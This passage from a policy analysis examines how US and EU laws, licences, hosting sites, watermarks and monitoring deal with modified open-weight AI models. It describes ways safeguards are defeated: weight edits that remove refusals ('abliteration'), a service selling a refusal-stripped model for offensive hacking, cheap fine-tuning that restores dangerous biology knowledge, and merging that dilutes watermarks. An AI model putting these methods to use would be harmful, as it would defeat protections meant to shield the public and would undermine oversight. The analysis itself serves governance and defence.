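The balance between attack and defence also varies by subject. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a strong model to find and repair flaws, so a short period of exclusive access may leave them better off. In biology, a vaccine or new treatment takes far longer to produce than a staged release would last. A developer could therefore reasonably release a model with strong cyber skills after giving defenders early access, but refuse to release one with comparable skills in biology.

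## How laws treat modified models

A company's release policy binds only that company, and most policies don't settle who is responsible once someone else has changed the model. Legislators have to settle this by deciding whether the original developer must anticipate modification, and at what point a person who modifies the model takes on duties of their own.

Most of these laws set that point by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For scale, Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative estimate for GPT-5 works out to about 6.4 × 10²⁵.

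| Law | Must the original developer anticipate modification? | When does a modifier take on duties? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes, explicitly | After fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Not explicitly | After training with more than 10²⁶ operations, though the wording leaves doubt about whose operations count |
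| EU AI Act | By implication, for the most capable models | After using more than a third of the original model's training compute |

### California's vetoed bill

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have put most of the burden on the original developer. It dealt with modified models in more detail than the state laws that followed.

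The bill applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, copies with their safeguards removed, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol. It would have had to include tests of whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and explain how those tests dealt with later modifications. The developer would not have been allowed to release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

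The bill came close to requiring developers to claim that a model was safe within a modification budget. It did not specify an attacker, but its limit on derivatives worked like a budget of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. For a model that only just met the bill's compute threshold, that is 30 per cent of the compute used in the original training. The legal standard was reasonable care, however, so a developer that tested well but wrongly concluded its model was safe might not have broken the law.

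Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a developer with the same duties as the original developer. If the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold, only the original developer would have been responsible.

The definition of a derivative was awkwardly drafted. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded the cheap modifications that researchers have found most effective at removing safeguards. But the duty to assess later modifications had no minimum cost, so a developer would still have had to consider them.

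An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier version of SB 1047 in which a model counted as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after fine-tuning. A later draft made modifiers responsible once they used a quarter of the model's original training compute. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that this draft also required developers who allowed fine-tuning to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had reached that threshold. The final version's fixed threshold was simpler because modifiers needed to count only their own training compute.

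### The objection about open models

*Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* disputes critics' claim that the bill would "outlaw open models". It says that most future open models would be too small for the bill to cover, and that most open models are derivatives whose makers would have no duties under it. If someone built on a large Llama model, Meta would be responsible for safety. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by supporters of the bill, says that a developer could still release a covered model openly after running safety tests and reaching a reasonable conclusion about its risk.

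These replies answer the charge that the bill banned openness, but a developer of open models would object to the exemption for small modifiers because it would leave the developer responsible for other people's changes, which it could neither see nor prevent.

The burden on developers would have depended on the model. If a model stayed far below the danger threshold even after serious attempts to fine-tune it for harm, its developer could have released it with good evidence of having taken reasonable care. If a model had dangerous knowledge and only its refusals kept users from getting it, the developer could hardly have called the remaining risk reasonable, and the bill was meant to prevent that release. The difficult case is a model near the threshold, because the developer's own fine-tuning can't settle whether release is reasonable.

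### How the state laws count later training

In September 2025 California enacted a narrower law, *California SB 53*, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois adopted much of its wording. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

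All three define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois kept this cumulative count in the enacted law. A company therefore cannot avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. If it trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

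The wording is less clear when two companies do the training. SB 53 and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. If one company releases a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds three times as much, roughly the proportion Cursor reported for Composer 2, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model.

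But the second company used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations itself. If only those count, neither company is a frontier developer, and nobody has duties for the finished model. If the training it inherited also counts, the second company is covered. Counting inherited training fits the cumulative definition of a frontier model better, but excluding it fits the wording about what the person has used. Counting it would also have the odd effect of making a hobbyist a frontier developer for spending $20 to fine-tune a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

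Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that California wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies and less capable systems. A small company that crosses the compute threshold must still publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but does not have to publish a risk assessment.

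New York originally had a separate rule that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to an article on JD Supra. The amendment removed this rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model is now covered only if its training meets the ordinary compute threshold, regardless of how much ability it gained from the original model.

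### What those laws expect the original developer to foresee

None of the three state laws expressly requires a developer to test its model before release by fine-tuning it to be harmful. SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses which tests to use.

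The law can still make a voluntary promise binding, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. Meta's policy commits it to training a model in the dangerous subject before an open release. If Meta uses that policy as its legal framework and the model is above the compute threshold, skipping the training would be a violation. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But a developer can drop the commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

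The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether a large developer has followed the law's requirements, including its own framework. An auditor could expose a company that promised worst-case tests and didn't run them, but would have no broken promise to report if the company had never committed to those tests.

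The state laws also include a version of the comparison with existing alternatives. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous release by arguing that a rival's model already provides the same information. This keeps the baseline from rising as each company adds a little more capability.

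The reporting rules are poorly suited to modified open models. New York requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened, and California allows 15 days from discovery. The original developer of an open model may hear of an incident only from the news. It may have to decide whether a heavily modified copy is still one of "its frontier models", the phrase both laws use. New York also lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so a dispute over a modified model could depend on how much the modifier contributed.

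### The European exemption and its limit

The EU AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the Act for modified models. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

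A provider must normally document its model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of openly released models are exempt from these duties if the licence allows free use, modification and redistribution, and if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

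A model loses the exemption if it carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, although the provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. A provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights are open.

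Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took about half of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. OpenAI still thought the model needed a worst-case test before release.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models above the threshold must include adversarial testing in their evaluations and consider risks from a model's release and use, which is broad enough to cover foreseeable fine-tuning by others. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code accounts for the fact that developers can't easily monitor open models after release by directing them towards safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model. Documentation and warnings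 help people who modify the model in good faith, but safeguards protect against bad-faith modification only to the extent that they survive further training.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order its provider to reduce the model's risks or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would do little about copies of an open model that people had already downloaded, but the model would be unusually easy to test because the Commission could download the weights and fine-tune them itself.

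### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

Training that the original provider does later remains part of the same model's life, in the Commission's view, and the provider's existing duties continue. When someone else modifies the model, that person becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use computing power as the indicator. If S is the original training compute and B is the compute used for the modification, both in operations, the line is

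B > S / 3.

A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold takes on duties for those changes, such as documenting them and the new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of safety duties.

Some developers don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model. If the modifier can't reasonably estimate it, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. This fallback limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model carried systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models, which the Commission generally identifies by a threshold of 10²³. Under Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b, a modifier could use 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 50 times the fallback limit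 for a model of that class.

A company can also become a provider without doing any training. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the provider.

### Two tests of the one-third rule

According to DeepSeek, training its V3 model took about 2.8 million processor-hours, and the added work for R1 took about 147,000. Processor-hours measure time, not operations, but both figures are for the same type of Nvidia chip, so their ratio is a reasonable estimate of the ratio of operations.

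| Modified model | Added training as a share of the original | Compared with the one-third line | Change in a published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, from V3 | About 5% | About a sixth of it | 15.6% → 79.8% on AIME 2024 |
| Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5 | About 300% | About nine times it | 47.3% → 61.7% on Terminal-Bench |
| Composer 2.5, from Kimi K2.5 | About 570% | About 17 times it | 47.3% → 69.3% on Terminal-Bench |

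DeepSeek would not have become a new provider by making R1, because it modified its own model, V3. But an independent company that downloaded V3 and did the same work would have stayed far below the compute threshold. The change would have counted as minor under the compute test, even though it turned a model that could solve few competition problems into one that could solve most of them.

The added training would have to be more than six times as large as estimated to reverse that result. R1's share may be even smaller when measured in operations, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which usually uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does.

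If Cursor's account of its compute is accurate, its training was far over the legal threshold, and a company that did the same and offered the result in the EU would become a provider. The scores in the table show that a company can make a very large gain on a recognised test without crossing that threshold. They don't show that R1 improved more than Composer 2, because the scores come from different tests.

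Training that restores dangerous abilities can be much smaller still. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempt to restore filtered biology knowledge used about 1/1,800 of the original training compute. The one-third threshold is about 600 times higher. Removing refusals takes even less compute. For gpt-oss, which cost an estimated $4.2 million to train, the threshold is equivalent to about $1.4 million of training. The attacker OpenAI assumed, with a budget of at least $1 million, could therefore do a great deal of harmful training without becoming a provider, and would be unlikely to follow the law anyway.

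### Who covers the changes below the line

In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the one-third line partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, though the Commission doesn't say so. On that reading, the original provider of a systemic-risk model should consider the model's worst-case capability up to a modification budget of S/3.

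That range is sensible in principle, because having the weights can help an attacker most when the budget is small, and no modifier takes responsibility for changes made on small budgets.

Under this rule, a model can still pass the systemic-risk threshold without any company having systemic-risk duties for it. Suppose an open model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The Commission's counting rules include the compute behind inherited weights, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold at which systemic risk is presumed. But the modification is only 22 per cent of the original compute, so the second company doesn't become a provider under the one-third test. The original developer has no systemic-risk duties either, because its model stayed below 10²⁵. This can happen to any model whose original training took between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations.

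The Commission could close the gap in a particular case, because the test is whether the model changed significantly and the one-third figure is only an indicator of that. It could also designate the model. Either step would probably come after the weights were public.

The one-third test also misses a series of small modifications by different groups, because it measures each one separately. A rule based on total modification since the last full safety assessment would catch them, as long as each group recorded its changes.

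### Why regulators chose compute

The Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to reserve processors for a large run. They can then find out which duties will apply without a finished model, a laboratory or access to secret test questions. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent.

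Setting the threshold as a share of the original compute also adjusts for model size. Training on the same documents takes more operations in a larger model, so a larger model would reach a fixed limit with less training data. A relative threshold avoids this, but it assumes that the amount of training data fairly indicates how much a model changes. R1's result is evidence against that assumption, as is the finding that ten examples can remove a model's refusals.

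California gives similar reasons for preferring a simple count of training compute. SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions from 2027. Reviewers must consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Few capability tests would do well on all of these criteria.

Another concern is the burden on small businesses. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that many European companies modify existing models and shouldn't be unduly burdened for small changes. The Commission says that modifiers will become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". If every hospital or translation service that adapted a model had to produce a full safety assessment, most would probably stop adapting models or ignore the rule.

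A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, however. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If training efficiency also triples each year, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The threshold would then cover more models but miss new ones as capable as those it was written for. California's legislature acknowledged the second problem in SB 53, which says that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

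### Triggers based on capability or purpose

US federal policy has moved towards a voluntary capability test. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets no compute threshold. It instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability, and the National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order rules out using its provisions to impose mandatory licensing or approval.

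This kind of test could identify a small model with unusual hacking ability, which a compute count would miss. But a developer can't run a classified test itself or predict the result before training. The order's benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, and if the agencies test an open model only as the developer supplies it, the result won't cover modified versions.

A law could require a new safety test whenever a modification raises a model's capability by a certain amount. This is close to the underlying aim of the EU guidelines, but it would be expensive to apply to everyone. Modifiers would need comparable scores for the old and new models, with refusals removed from both, and would learn only after training whether they had legal duties. Thousands of modified models are already public, many from individuals without access to good biology or cyber tests.

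Legislators could limit the regulatory burden by setting a low compute threshold that triggers only a short test, and reserving full duties for models that do badly on it. A threshold of 1 per cent of the original model's training compute would have covered training like R1's. It would not have covered the removal of refusals, so the original developer would need to test for that before release.

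Laws could also base duties on the field the training is intended for. Anyone who trained a model on virus sequences or cyberattack exercises would have to assess the result, however little compute they used. This rule would cover the $2 of training that restored part of Evo 2's missing ability. It would also cover many vaccine researchers and security teams, and it would miss general training that happens to improve hacking.

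China has regulated the services that use generative AI. Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that China's 2023 interim measures applied to both open and closed models but concentrated on content, intellectual property and users' rights. Such rules can hold a company responsible for its modified model's output to the public, but they give developers little guidance on what to test before publishing weights.

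All these triggers depend on the modifier cooperating or being identifiable. A person who strips a model's safeguards to plan an attack will not file documentation, whatever the threshold. A duty to test is most likely to have an effect when it applies to the original developer before release and to legitimate companies that retrain models at scale, because laws can reach both.

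## Tracing and restricting modified models in circulation

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can alter them and publish the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes graded access to AI systems, notes that no mechanism exists for evaluating these versions before people use them. As people modify each other's versions, the models in use differ more and more from the one the developer tested. Licences, hosting sites' rules, tracing a model's origin, and monitoring still allow some control after release.

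### Counting the altered models

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*. Many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of far fewer base releases. Only a small fraction are labeled as having had their safeguards removed.

News organisations have counted that fraction in different ways. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives figures for models labelled "abliterated", meaning someone has edited the weights directly to stop the model refusing. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) includes two further labels. The Irish Times carried figures for one free tool that removes refusals. The tool's author gave those figures to the Financial Times.

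| Date | What the figure covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "Abliterated" models on Hugging Face | About 600 | WXXI News |
| May 2026 | The same label | Over 6,000 | WXXI News |
| July 2026 | The same label and two others | Over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker |
| 2026 | Models made with one tool since its release in 2025 | Over 3,500 | The tool's author, in The Irish Times |
| 2026 | Downloads of models made with that tool | 13 million | The tool's author, in The Irish Times |

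The first two rows suggest roughly tenfold growth. The July figure isn't directly comparable because it covers more labels. The tool's author has an interest in showing that it is popular, and the newspaper reported no independent check of his numbers.

Even accurate counts would be a poor measure of danger. Several people may strip the safeguards from the same base model and upload it in several sizes, so 6,500 uploads could come from far fewer originals. Thirteen million downloads average about 3,700 per model, but one person can download many versions, and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly. A label also doesn't prove that the safeguards are gone or that the model still works well. One uploader claims that a stripped version of GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, but the figure comes from their own tests.

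Evidence about how modified models are used is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the removal tool to someone planning scam calls. Neither case shows that the model gave useful help or that an attack followed. Security researchers also use such models, and law enforcement may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

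### Selling access to a stripped model

People no longer need to download anything to use a large model without refusals. Within weeks of Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, the Palo Alto start-up Abliteration launched a version with its refusals removed, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company advertises it for offensive cyber work that other models decline. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can use it in a web browser or connect their own software to it.

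GLM-5.3 was a capable model before anyone modified it. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete software exploits without human help. In the paper's tests, it produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. The paper comes from Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model that September. Abliteration says its modified version keeps all of the original's reasoning and coding ability, though that is the seller's own claim.

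Hardware requirements limit misuse less when a company like Abliteration supplies the hardware without most of the usual filters. But a company is easier to control than a model file because it can see requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. Abliteration already refuses to produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it offers a moderation layer that customers can set up. It had no robust identity checks at launch.

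Its co-founder argues that defenders need to quickly reproduce what attackers do. That is a reasonable argument for giving security teams access, but not for failing to check whether a customer is a security team.

### Licences

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes a licence that forbids certain uses of an open programming model. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must include the same or similar use restrictions and supply documentation at least as good as the original's.

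This family of licences, called RAIL, spread quickly at first. In September 2022, 0.54 per cent of Hugging Face's model repositories used one type of RAIL licence, according to a count cited in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) examined 174,163 repositories that stated a licence and found that RAIL licences were the second most common kind on the site by January 2024.

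Most of the leading models have no such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4 per cent of the top 500 open-weight models had permissive licences of the kind used for ordinary software. Only about a fifth carried use restrictions: 17.8 per cent had custom licences with rules on use, and 3.4 per cent were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy. GLM-5.3's MIT licence has no use restrictions that Z.ai could enforce against Abliteration.

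A model's use restrictions can also get lost when someone fine-tunes it and publishes the result under an ordinary software licence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) says that this leaves severe uncertainty about what later users may do. Distillation is harder still, because a software licence doesn't clearly settle whether a model trained on another model's answers is a derivative of it.

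A developer might be unable to enforce its terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that model creators may have no copyright in the weights they release. They would then have to rely on contract, which is little help against a third party who never agreed to the terms. The paper mentions a lawsuit that the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than the models' creators, brought against companies that had modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

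Licence terms can still restrict a modified model without a court case, but only if a hosting site chooses to apply them. Hugging Face once took down a model fine-tuned to imitate Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying project, which prohibited political uses.

A licence can also require developers to report on the modified models they make. According to *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), the research institute AI2 required anyone who made a derivative of its models to complete a report on the derivative's impact. Such reports could give the original developer a useful list of what people have built, although someone planning misuse would be unlikely to submit one.

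### Hosting sites

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 and another GLM-5.3 model with its refusals removed, this time asking users to accept conditions before downloading. Other uploaders were still openly marketing models for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

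The policy depends on what a model is designed for, and removing refusals doesn't show that. A moderator who relies on the name and description will catch people who advertise a harmful purpose, but an uploader can publish the same weights under a blander name. To do better, the site would have to test models itself, and a test of hacking ability would also flag tools that defenders use.

Hugging Face's record on sexual deepfakes is not encouraging, even though its rule on them is much clearer. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many tools that broke the site's ban on nonconsensual sexual content, after earlier investigations had led the company to remove some. A ban on one site can also push material to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how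 users re-uploaded models to Hugging Face after Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned them.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, its service for running AI applications on its own cloud. It could filter their output, much as the developer of a closed model can. But the nonprofit AI Forensics found output moderation in only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited in mid-2026, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

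How much a removal achieves depends partly on how hard the model is to remake. If somebody can strip a model's refusals in ten minutes, taking down a stripped copy delays a skilled person by only ten minutes. It may still stop people who can't or won't run the software, who are probably the largest group. Removing a model that a company spent $5 million training in biology would achieve more, because few people could rebuild it. A site with limited staff would do more good by looking for models with expensive added abilities than by removing every model labelled "uncensored", though it would have to take down the expensive ones before many people had copied them.

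The removal tools are a separate problem. GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the removal tool in the table, bans material that directly supports ongoing attacks or malware campaigns. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because it is useful for education and security research. The tool's author told NPR, in a story carried by WXXI News, that he is working to keep the tool available if platforms start taking down stripped models.

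Hugging Face's future policy is uncertain because Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia has promised that developers will still be able to upload and download models. Qazinform cites a security publication that found no evidence linking the October removal to Nvidia. Lee reports in *With Jensen Huang Gone, Hugging Face’s CEO Is Doubling Down* that the deal should close in the first half of 2027. However, Nvidia's chief executive, a strong supporter of open models, has resigned since the agreement.

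Some bloggers have urged people to save copies of their favourite models, including GLM-5.3, while they can. A restriction that people expect can therefore increase the number of private copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread, and suggests that developers offer a safer replacement so that people stop using the old version sooner. Ordinary users would probably switch, but someone who wants the old version's dangerous ability has no reason to.

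### Tracing a model to its base

People don't always say which model they started from (Cursor didn't when it launched Composer 2), and an uploader's description may be wrong or missing. If the base model were known, its developer could see which of its releases people are modifying, and a hosting site could apply a licence or find other copies of a model it has removed.

If the weights are available, an investigator can compare them with those of known models. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a derivative is usually much closer to its parent than to any other model. If the model is available only as an online service, the investigator must look for characteristic patterns in its answers, which is harder because the operator can change the instructions or filter the output.

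A developer can make tracing easier by building a watermark into the weights before release. *Turning Your Strength into Watermark* (2023) does this by training a model on texts that carry a hidden signal, which the owner can later look for in the model's answers. After further fine-tuning on unrelated data, the signal was weaker but still detectable, with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that an unmarked model would show a signal at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time.

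A watermark test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate may be adequate for checking one suspicious model, but it would be useless for searching a whole site, because it would flag 150,000 of three million unmarked models. Lowering the rate to one in a million would reduce the expected number of false alarms to three, but the stricter test may miss watermarks weakened by fine-tuning.

Merging is a particular threat. Suppose θ stands for the unmarked weights and δ for the change that adds the watermark. Averaging the marked model with an unmarked copy gives

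(θ + δ + θ) / 2 = θ + δ/2.

Each merge with the unmarked copy halves the change, so only an eighth remains after three merges. Detectability doesn't necessarily fall at the same rate, but the change that produces the signal keeps shrinking.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents what it describes as the first watermark for open models designed to survive merging. The watermark makes the model's text recognisable, so it could also help identify the model behind an online service. Earlier tests merged a marked model only with its unmarked base. The new tests add merges of several fine-tuned models, repeated merges and three merging methods, and they indicate that merging with the unmarked base is a good stand-in for the worst case. A developer can make that attack harder by marking the base model as well as the finished one, so that no unmarked version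 is ever published.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) sets out a broader test that also covers fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation (storing the weights with less precision to save memory). It leaves out reinforcement learning on the grounds that few people then used it on open models. This omission is now significant because reinforcement learning produced much of the added ability in R1 and Composer 2. A watermark that exists only in the weights also doesn't pass to a distilled model, which has its own weights.

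The UK AI Security Institute says people can evade these techniques with some effort, but it compares the techniques to fingerprints in criminal investigations, which are useful even though careful criminals wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle to adoption is getting distribution platforms to build the techniques in. A platform could compare each upload with known base models and automatically fill in the parent model when none is listed.

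### Monitoring use

An open model can run on a laptop with no internet connection, so its developer has no logs of what people ask.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three CAISI workshops. The obstacles it lists include the difficulty of keeping logs across scattered computers and a lack of shared information about incidents and model components. It leaves open who should do the monitoring. For an open model, that has to be whoever runs each copy. A hospital may keep good records of its own system, but it cannot see anyone else's and may not tell the original developer what it finds. The paper also does not cover the wider spread of models, which a developer would need to track to find derivatives of its model.

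Researchers can sometimes measure demand directly. AI Forensics put an image-editing application on Hugging Face that recorded requests without producing any images. In a week it received 1,081 submissions, 73 per cent of them sexual, although the application did not advertise that use. These records are much better evidence of demand than a download count. But they cover only one kind of tool for one week, and someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to enter their ideas into an application run by strangers.

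### Testing the versions people have made

Modified models are easier to study than their users, because anyone can download a public one and test it. A developer could regularly select the most popular versions of its model, along with any advertised as having new skills in biology or hacking, and rerun its dangerous-capability tests on them.

The highest score among the tested derivatives is a lower bound on what people have already achieved with the model. If that score is 52 and malicious fine-tuning before release reached only 40, the pre-release estimate is now at least 12 points too low.

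The derivative's date helps explain the difference. If a version scoring 52 appears within a month of release, better methods have had little time to develop, so the developer's own attempt was probably too weak. If nothing passes 40 for a year and a version then reaches 52, newer methods or stronger teacher models are a more likely cause. Repeating such tests over several releases would let a developer base its safety margin on measurements instead of guesses. Other companies could also use the results if the developer published them.

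A low D is much less informative. The people most likely to train a model for an attack have good reasons to keep it private, so the public versions omit some of the most important cases. To partly correct for this, a developer could itself fine-tune the strongest public derivatives for harm, since an attacker can start from those as easily as from the original.
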